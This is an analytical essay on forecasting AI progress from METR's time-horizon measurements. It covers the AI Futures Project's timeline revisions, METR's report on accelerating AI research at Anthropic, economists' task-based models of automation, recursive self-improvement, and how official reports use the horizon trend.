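The physicist who blogs as titotal had attacked superexponential growth in June 2025, in a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. One complaint was that the model's dates depended very little on the starting horizon. The same is true of the illustration above. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at 12 hours or 12 seconds, so such a forecast uses little of METR's data.

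A defender of the 10% version could fairly treat four months as the doubling time for agents at 12 hours, with slower doublings for weaker agents, but the curve should then also fit past progress. Run backwards from 12 hours, the 10% version takes about 11 years to reach three seconds, one of the values that Kwa considered for GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-2 only seven years before Opus 4.6. Shrinkage of about 5% fits that interval much better, as does 2.5% if GPT-2's horizon was half a second. These rates give an infinite horizon in 2032 and 2039, respectively. This calculation uses only the two ends of the record, so it can't exclude a sharper acceleration that began recently.

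The curve may also have the wrong shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. The paper found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models could have moved progress from one steady pace to a faster one, which would explain the shorter doubling times since 2024 without implying that they will keep getting shorter.

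### From *AI 2027* to the later models

*AI 2027* made this kind of forecasting famous. In the scenario, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The forecast was less certain than the title suggests. *Introducing AI 2027*, a contributor's post on Astral Codex Ten, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

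In April 2025 the group argued that horizons were doubling faster than every seven months, METR's headline figure. A few days later, OpenAI's newest models matched the faster trend, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures*.

The timelines model did less well. Its median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, was December 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes, in effect conceding part of the critics' case in advance, so he gave 2030 as his personal median. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to right.

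In December 2025 the group replaced the model with its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. The new model tracks effective compute, the computing power used for training adjusted for software improvements. The forecasters used horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder would need, so they still had to choose a horizon.

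In April 2026, months after setting the required 80% horizon at three years, the AI Futures Project cut it to one year. It also lowered its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder, moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

If the 80% horizon was 2.4 hours in February 2026, a fifth of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, and grows exponentially, it reaches three years in April 2031 with 5.5-month doublings, or one year in July 2029 with 4.25-month doublings. Lowering the requirement alone brings the date forward by about nine months, and faster doubling alone by about 14. Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier because his model includes accelerating growth. New measurements can justify the faster doubling, but the lower requirement is much closer to a judgment call.

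Kwa responded with a simpler model, published in February 2026. METR describes it on its research notes page as based on the AI Futures model but with only eight parameters. It predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Kokotajlo's date is for a different milestone, the automated coder, so the gap between the two dates isn't purely a disagreement. Kwa argued that even rough estimates of more direct measures, such as uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up people's work), would give tighter forecasts than the horizon.

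The AI Futures Project came to a similar view. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, considered the horizon method usable but badly flawed. They didn't know which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also noted that strong disagreement about superexponential growth led to vastly different dates. They kept the horizon as one of three methods but gave the most weight to coding uplift.

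Their simplest uplift model also has a starting value, a growth law and a milestone. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the excess of this speedup factor over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, so the model predicts an automated coder around May 2028. If the milestone is 32-fold instead, the middle estimate from the full model, the date is only three or four months later. Raising the required time horizon from one year to three adds 1.6 doublings, more than twice as many as raising the speedup milestone from 20-fold to 32-fold.

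Uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between conflicting sources. The forecasters concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that horizons are easier to measure.

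Their third method extrapolates the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the parameters for all three himself. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but admitted they might still have favored their existing views without noticing.

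They also compare *AI 2027* with what has happened since. In August they judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and that at 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Second Thoughts objected to an earlier score of 65% because that average relied mainly on measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. Uplift, which bears more directly on what AI can do in practice, was at only 17% of its predicted value. A reply to the newsletter, apparently from one of the scenario's authors, pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. By the August update, the forecasters had also lowered their estimate of how much uplift existed when the scenario began, so some of the shortfall in uplift reflects a wrong starting point. Neither point answers the objection that the average depends on which measures go into it.

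*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, questions whether the horizon is coherent enough to forecast from. If it isn't, a better growth law won't fix the forecasts. The forecasters' move to uplift and revenue makes their forecasts less vulnerable to this objection, though they moved for other reasons.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The biggest change to these forecasts in 2026 came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not from a time horizon. For the assessment, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal benchmark scores, computing use and staff surveys, including results for unreleased models.

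Their public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR's overall estimate that the pace has doubled covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

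These are index points per year, and converting them into hours takes a further assumption. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about Claude Mythos Preview, converted the model's jump on the index into 2.86 doublings of Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, which gave 87 hours. The upper bound of METR's own interval for an early version of the model was 55 hours. METR doesn't trust its values in that range, so the mismatch isn't decisive, but it is a good reason not to treat points and hours as interchangeable.

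The same problem arises with the report on Anthropic. If horizons had sped up as much as the index, their doubling time would have fallen from four months to about two. METR's horizon update two weeks later reportedly had a doubling time of 3.6 months. This may be partly because the index results included three unreleased models, while the horizon update covered public ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks that reading no longer fits once the internal models are included.

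METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast, METR reasoned that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, since progress picked up at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these estimates very little weight, because staff answered with little thought and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's.

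Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

The figure METR could publish depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is the scores catching up with the models' actual abilities.

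METR added its own caveats, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast. But the estimate could turn out too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

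The philosopher Toby Ord made the sharpest criticism of the index result. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After adjusting for that jump, he found that progress on the scores had sped up by a factor of only about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the finding but was convinced after testing it against public data.

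Ord's correction matters a great deal for the forecasts. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If the acceleration is 1.4-fold, the same calculation gives 1.3, the top of the range that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. Greenblatt nonetheless accepted METR's result, called his earlier forecast seriously wrong, and now considers superintelligence within one or two years much more likely.

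### The November revisions

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

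METR's report was their biggest reason. They calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August they had thought reality was moving more slowly than the scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, an acceleration that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

They then estimated the new date in several ways:

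| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

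Research taste here means skill at choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue. None of the methods starts from a time horizon, although the horizon was central to the group's model less than a year earlier.

The dates agree quite well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on Anthropic's data, METR's interpretation of it or the reports of people who use the models. If METR misjudged how much AI was helping at Anthropic, several of the dates would shift in the same direction.

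The February 2027 date deserves the most caution. The forecasters kept their existing model, discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate, and took the median of the rest. Since that much acceleration was very unlikely under the model, the date comes from an unusual minority of its simulations. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, they got later dates. Lifland and colleagues called their attempts to explain the model's failure highly preliminary, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors.

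Mowshowitz also took METR's report seriously but was more cautious. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people were treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. He also thought that anyone who changed their views a lot because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress all along.

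### The case for slower growth

*metr time horizons now 10x year* argues that growth in time horizons is likely to slow because much of the recent growth came from reinforcement learning. Companies could cheaply multiply the computing power they used for this training while the amount was small, but another tenfold increase becomes very expensive once it takes up a sizable share of their budgets. The post's author expected doubling times to start lengthening in 2026 and to return to seven months in 2027. Ord similarly argues that recent gains came mainly from letting models use more computing power while they work, which can't keep growing at the same rate either.

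A slowdown would hardly affect near milestones. If the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 kept doubling every four months, it would reach a work-month in May 2027 and a work-year in July 2028. If the doubling time instead rose to seven months at the end of 2026, the horizon would reach them in August 2027 and September 2029. People who disagree by several years about when the automated coder will arrive can therefore expect similar results from METR's next few measurements.

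By November 2026 the predicted slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's trend. METR's researchers at Anthropic also saw no significant shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would hold back progress over the next 12 months. But they had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the project and were not confident in this conclusion. The forecasts also assume that nobody chooses to slow down. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues for longer timelines on different grounds, citing agents' weaker results on real research work.

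The link between horizons and research speed is still uncertain. In the same LessWrong post, the author guessed that models with six-month horizons would probably be enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies, and expected such models in early 2028 if growth didn't slow. METR estimated roughly that speedup at Anthropic in October 2026, when the best public models reportedly had horizons of about a week. Six months of work is about 25 times as long, or more than four and a half doublings. Anthropic's internal models were better than the public ones, and METR's estimate may be too high. But if it is even roughly right, a forecaster could have extrapolated the horizon correctly and still dated the acceleration of AI research more than a year too late.

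## How economists read it: one input to the cost of automating work

Forecasters have to guess how long a horizon an agent needs before it can replace a programmer. Economists mostly avoid that question because their task-based model treats a job as a bundle of tasks. In this model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine does it more cheaply at the quality the firm requires. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, credit David Autor and his co-authors with popularizing the model in 2003. Autor's group found that American work moved away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998 mostly because the tasks within occupations changed, which counts of job titles don't capture, and much less because people changed occupations.

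A time horizon helps a firm estimate how often an agent will succeed at a task, which is one part of deciding whether to automate it. The firm also needs to know what a person costs, what it costs to run the agent and check its work, and how much damage a bad result would do. Because these differ between firms, two firms can correctly make opposite choices about the same agent and task.

### When delegating a task pays

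As an illustration, suppose a firm gives a task to an agent and someone checks the result. The check always catches a failure, and a person then redoes the whole task. If p is the agent's success rate, delegating costs on average

AI cost + checking cost + (1 − p) · human cost

The firm saves money when this is less than the human cost, which means

p > (AI cost + checking cost) / human cost

Suppose a task takes a person four hours, an agent costs almost nothing to run, and the person checking its work earns as much as the worker. If checking takes one hour, delegating the task saves money when the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time, so an agent that usually fails can be worth using. If checking takes three hours, the agent has to succeed more than 75% of the time, so one that usually succeeds can still waste money.

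Letting the agent retry doesn't lower the success rate it needs to be cheaper than a person. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, the firm would pay for 1/p attempts and checks on average, which is cheaper than a person under the same condition as a single attempt. Retrying would still increase the savings. If a task takes a person four hours, a check takes one hour and the agent succeeds half the time, a single attempt saves one hour on average and repeated attempts save two. But GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours, and on tasks like those each retry only adds another check.

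Unnoticed errors matter much more. Suppose the one-hour check misses a tenth of the failures, and each missed failure costs the firm as much as 40 hours of work. The average failure then costs as much as 7.6 hours of work instead of four, and the required success rate rises from 25% to 61%. The table also shows the 50% horizon an agent would need to reach each success rate on the four-hour task, using METR's formula and the earlier invented agent's steepness of 0.62.

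| Check on a four-hour task | Success rate needed | 50% horizon needed |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, catches every failure | 25% | 1 h 10 min |
| One hour, misses a tenth of failures at 40 hours each | 61% | 6.4 hours |
| Three hours, catches every failure | 75% | 14 hours |
| One hour, misses a tenth of failures at 400 hours each | 93% | 74 hours |

The first and last rows are six doublings apart, or two years of growth if horizons double every four months, even though the task is four hours long in both. A forecast of when agents will have a four-hour horizon is therefore not enough to predict when firms will stop paying people for four-hour tasks.

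Faster checking can do as much as a better agent to make longer tasks worth delegating. If checking always takes half as long as the work, tasks up to the agent's 50% horizon are worth delegating. If a firm halves that checking time, it can delegate tasks 3.4 times as long to the same agent. At four months per doubling, the horizon would take about seven months to grow by that much.

### Worker ratings of thousands of tasks

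METR measured how steeply success falls with task length in software and related fields, so economists have reason to ask whether it falls as fast in other work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group tested this on a far wider range of jobs in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They started with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the US government database that breaks occupations into tasks, and used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 on which it estimated a language model could save at least 10% of the time.

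GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed. Forty-one language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long each example would take a worker and rated five answers to it from 1 to 9. They were not told that AI had written the answers. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits as just good enough, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that. The July 2026 version of the study uses 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible time estimates and similar problems.

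Across all models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% a full 9. Task length made little difference. The success rate averaged 60% and was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long. In roughly half of O*NET's 22 job families, the researchers detected no effect of length.

They describe two ways in which AI could spread through such tasks. In a crashing wave, success drops sharply beyond a certain task length, and each new model raises that length. Workers whose tasks are just over the limit see AI go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, the success rate barely changes with task length, and each new model raises it at every length. The ratings fit a rising tide, since models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about as much on long tasks as on short ones. The advantage of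 larger models over smaller ones, however, was mostly on short tasks.

On tasks of an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Failure rates were halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the trend continued to 2030, models would do most of these tasks at the minimum standard 88% to 97% of the time. Mertens and colleagues consider that an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow.

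The success curve is several times flatter than METR's. Its slope is 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length, against 1.08 when the researchers ran the same kind of analysis on METR's data. Per doubling, the slopes are about 0.08 and 0.33. METR's 50% and 80% horizons imply a steeper slope of 0.54 to 0.69 per doubling. Analyzing agents of very different ability together would flatten the curve, which may explain why the researchers' figure for METR's data is lower.

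Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. Dropping METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope of METR's curve, and fitting each of their own models separately didn't produce steep curves either. Errors in estimated task durations would flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think the kind of task is a more likely cause, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers.

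The slope for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, almost the same as the overall figure, so the field of work can't be the whole explanation. The format of the test probably matters more. METR's agents take many actions in a row, and an early mistake can ruin the result, while the models in this study wrote one short answer with everything they needed in front of them. The researchers point out that the 700-word limit should have hurt long tasks most, which would make the curve steeper. But GPT-5 had removed examples that required outside files or anything other than text, and the study couldn't include work that depends on exchanges with other people, and long projects involve a lot of both. The flat curve is good evidence about work that someone can describe in a paragraph and deliver on two pages, but much weaker evidence about a month-long project.

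### Why doubling times from different tests don't compare

Mertens and colleagues also calculated how fast the feasible task length was doubling and got 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's trend. That doesn't mean that AI is improving faster at office work than at software. In METR's formula, if the log odds of success rise by an amount Δ on tasks of every length, the new horizon is

H · 2^(Δ/b)

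where b is the steepness. Raising success from 50% to 60% on tasks at the horizon is a Δ of about 0.41. If b is 0.6, the horizon becomes 1.6 times as long. If b is 0.1, it becomes more than 16 times as long. The agent has improved equally in both cases, but on a flat curve one has to move much further to the right before success is back down to 50%.

With the study's slope of 0.27, raising the success rate on 90-minute tasks from 60% to 70% is equivalent to raising the length of task that models complete 60% of the time from 90 minutes to about 65 hours. The same improvement can sound gradual or revolutionary, depending on the measure.

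Answers better than an average worker's had the shortest doubling time, at 1.6 months, but the failure rate at that standard took 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, longer than at the minimum standard.

Comparing success rates is fairer. Suppose an agent now succeeds on half the tasks of some length. A year later, it would succeed on about 59% at the pace Mertens and colleagues found, and about 86% with a steepness of 0.6 and a doubling every four months, which is closer to METR's results. In log odds, METR's agents improved about five times as fast, or almost three times if the steepness is 0.33, even though their doubling time was longer. Mertens and colleagues prefer success rates for this reason. They warn that an almost flat curve of success against task length would have an extremely short doubling time even if hardly any more work became automatable.

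Going by the same numbers, even the crashing wave would probably take years. With a steepness of 0.6 and a four-month doubling time, success on a given task takes about two and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%. At the rate in the worker ratings, it takes about 12 years.

### From task lengths to jobs

An overly simple way to forecast automation is to count each task in the economy as automated once the horizon in METR's trend passes the time the task takes a person. In the worker ratings, half of the examples take a person 2.75 hours or less and nine in ten take 25 hours or less. A horizon that doubles every four months grows from 2.75 to 25 hours in about 13 months, so the automated share would rise from half to nine tenths in that time.

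This calculation replaces the gradual success curve with a sudden drop at the horizon. It also assumes that 50% success is enough to replace a worker and that a horizon measured on software applies to all other work. When Mertens and colleagues measured success directly, it rose by eight to ten percentage points a year.

The length of a task also doesn't show how much of a job it takes up. A clerk who answers 40 six-minute enquiries a day spends four hours on them. If the same clerk writes a 20-hour report every quarter, that averages less than 20 minutes a day. An agent that could only answer the enquiries would affect the clerk's job far more than one that could only write the report, though its time horizon could be 200 times shorter.

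Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated these shares of working time for nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks. O*NET surveys workers about how often they do each task, but not about how long it takes. When they asked a language model for durations directly, the answers added up to more hours than people work. So they asked GPT-5.2 only which of two tasks takes longer to do once, and calculated durations that fit both the resulting ranking and a seven-hour working day. For 64% of occupations, no durations fit the whole ranking, so they dropped parts of it.

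Ten or eleven workers in each of five occupations then ranked the same tasks. The calculated rankings matched the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical individual worker's did. This is decent support for the order of the tasks, but nobody timed the work, so the estimated hours are much less certain than METR's measured human times.

Measuring a job's exposure to AI by share of working time instead of share of tasks changes which jobs look vulnerable. Under a widely cited method from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), language models could greatly speed up 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping treatment records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks fill only 16% of the therapist's working time. For actuaries, the share rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of time, because a few long analytical tasks take up most of their day. When the researchers weighted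 tasks by time, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped off the list, nine of them clerical or customer service jobs.

Records of how people already use AI also link task length to jobs. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, had Claude read anonymized transcripts from November 2025 and judge whether each task succeeded and how long a person would have needed. For requests from companies' own software, success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In the Claude chat app, success fell so slowly that the 50% point, about 19 hours, is an extrapolation. Chat users can correct Claude as they go, which may in effect split a long task into short ones.

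Appel and colleagues compare these figures with METR's two-hour horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR gives every agent the same tasks, while users bring the tasks they expect Claude to manage. If users avoid tasks they think Claude will fail, its measured success rate will be higher than its rate on work in general. If they bring harder work to a better model, the success rate might not show the improvement. The curves are also flat, so small errors in judging success can move the 50% horizon a lot. An AI model from Claude's own developer did the judging, and on a curve with a steepness of 0.1, judging success too generously by 2.5 percentage points doubles the horizon.

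Appel and colleagues made better use of the success rates by combining them with estimates of working time to calculate what share of a worker's day Claude could complete successfully. People had used Claude for only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of the day, and Claude usually succeeds at it. People had used Claude for half of microbiologists' tasks, but not for the most time-consuming one, hands-on research with laboratory equipment.

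### What happens to the tasks people keep

Even perfect estimates of time and success for each task wouldn't be enough to forecast a whole job, because the tasks affect each other's value. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs where task qualities multiply, so one badly done task lowers the value of all the others. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

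Suppose a consultant's job consists of analysis and presentation, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and the value of the work is the product of the two qualities. If the analysis has a quality of 0.5, improving the presentation from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.05 to the value. If a machine does the analysis instead and raises its quality to 0.9, the same improvement adds 0.09, and the consultant has more time for the presentation. Automating half of the job has made the other half more valuable, and the consultant's pay could rise.

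Pay can rise in this way only while some valuable task still needs a person. The multiplication can also work against automation, because a machine that does the analysis at a quality of 0.3 lowers the value of all the other work, however cheap the machine is.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adoption can happen in jumps even if AI improves smoothly, which complicates the rising tide. Automating one task changes the payoff from automating others, so a firm may find it best to automate several together or none of them. They also argue that when tasks depend on each other, exposure indices overstate how many workers AI will displace, because the indices add up the risk to each task separately. Weighting the tasks by time, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do, doesn't remove this problem.

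Appel and colleagues earlier estimated that widespread use of AI at current levels would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth over a decade. They now roughly estimate that allowing for failed tasks cuts this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. If the tasks within a job are also hard to substitute for one another, so that the ones AI can't speed up limit the gain from the rest, the estimate falls to between 0.6 and 0.8. If workers can instead shift easily towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points before allowing for failures. The assumption about how easily tasks substitute for one another therefore affects the estimate at least as much as the success rate does.

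The best economic argument for caring about long horizons is that handing work back and forth between people and AI is costly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps and lets firms give AI several steps in a row without a person in between. A firm may then let AI do a step that a person would do better, because bringing in the person would cost more than the improvement is worth. The paper's evidence fits this model, since AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also does the neighboring ones, and jobs in which the suitable steps are scattered use less AI.

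The time AI saves can rise sharply once it is reliable enough to do several steps between checks. In a simple example, three steps take a person an hour each, and a check takes half an hour whether it covers one step or all three. If AI succeeds on each step 60% of the time, checking after every step saves 18 minutes. Checking only at the end saves nine, because all three steps succeed just 22% of the time and a person has to redo all of them when any step fails. At 90% per step, separate checks save 72 minutes and a single check at the end saves 101. The single check saves more time once success on each step passes about 74%. An agent that can complete long tasks is therefore valuable partly because it needs fewer checks per hour of work.

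Job market data can't yet show which of these effects is stronger. Poleg, in *AI Task Horizons Rose as Software Hiring Stayed Weak*, plots METR's horizons next to US job postings for software developers, which have stayed below their February 2020 level while horizons rose sharply. Poleg warns that this is not evidence that AI caused the weak hiring. Many other things affect how many developers companies try to hire.

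### Whether AI-assisted research feeds on itself

AI research is also a job made of tasks, and the AI it produces can do some of them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this would lead to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI would keep speeding up its own progress even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. Tom Cunningham, who leads the group, is the METR researcher who raised the concern about biased time estimates.

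Better AI helps to find better algorithms, and better algorithms make the next AI more capable. The loop sustains itself if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

return to research · effect of AI capability on research effort · effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

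They estimate the return to research by comparing how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark average that METR also used at Anthropic, and estimate the effect of algorithms at about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

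They estimate that each additional point has recently raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear effect on engineers' productivity when it came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported being four times as productive with AI, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. A rate of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

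The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only human labor, while research needs computing power for experiments as well, and AI doesn't make chips any faster. If labor accounted for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labor productivity would raise the total by about 60%, or 3% per point.

Other doubts point in the opposite direction. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect has been growing. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the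 9% average. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort was growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher. Their conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but the data could easily support a different one.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress while companies add staff and computing power. Companies were adding both all along, so METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself.

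A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process comes to need almost no computing power, the total falls by only almost half. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, since AI will probably help more with the parts of research where results are easy to check. They also stress that automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee an acceleration, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

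For anyone who infers economic change from a chart of horizons, the most important point is that the loop requires only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms. AI could improve rapidly at those, and at other work that a program can check, while improving slowly at the abilities most businesses need. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

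## How policymakers read it: an indicator of how soon to act

Executives can wait to see whether AI raises productivity, but governments have less room to wait because a new law or agency takes years to set up, and AI may have changed a great deal by then. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Time horizons appeal to officials because they come with a trend, which gives officials a date to work back from.

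### What official documents kept and left out

The International AI Safety Report makes the fullest official use of horizons. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations. Its projections use the 80% horizon instead of the better-known 50% one. It puts that horizon at about 30 minutes, doubling every seven months, and projects that agents could complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. It also repeats METR's main caveats that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions, and that METR's tasks lack the incomplete information, limited resources and coordination with other agents that real projects involve.

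Those caveats are in the chapter on capabilities. The summary at the front says that agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, but few people would call an agent that fails one time in five reliable. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* reports the doubling time and the projections but doesn't mention a success rate in its account of the trend.

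The choice of trend matters more than the wording. A 30-minute horizon at the start of 2026 would reach 58 hours, or about seven working days, by the start of 2030 if it doubled every seven months, but more than 2,000 hours, or about a work-year, if it doubled every four. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025, so they couldn't use METR's January 2026 re-estimate, but anyone who still quotes "several days by 2030" is assuming the slower, seven-month doubling.

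One number in the chapter also looks wrong. A technical note states that models with 50% success at 2.5 hours fall below 25% at four hours. But a curve like METR's that passes through 80% at 30 minutes and 50% at 2.5 hours gives about 40% at four hours. The lower figure could lead officials to think that success drops sharply just beyond the horizon.

In January 2026, the US president's Council of Economic Advisers discussed task length under "Key Metrics to Track" in its report *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). Because productivity statistics respond too late, the Council compares such metrics to housing starts, which economists watch for early signs of where the economy is heading. It says that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every seven months for six years, but gives no success rate and doesn't mention that the tasks come from software. It does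 include METR's caveat that agents can't yet carry out substantive projects or replace even a remote executive assistant.

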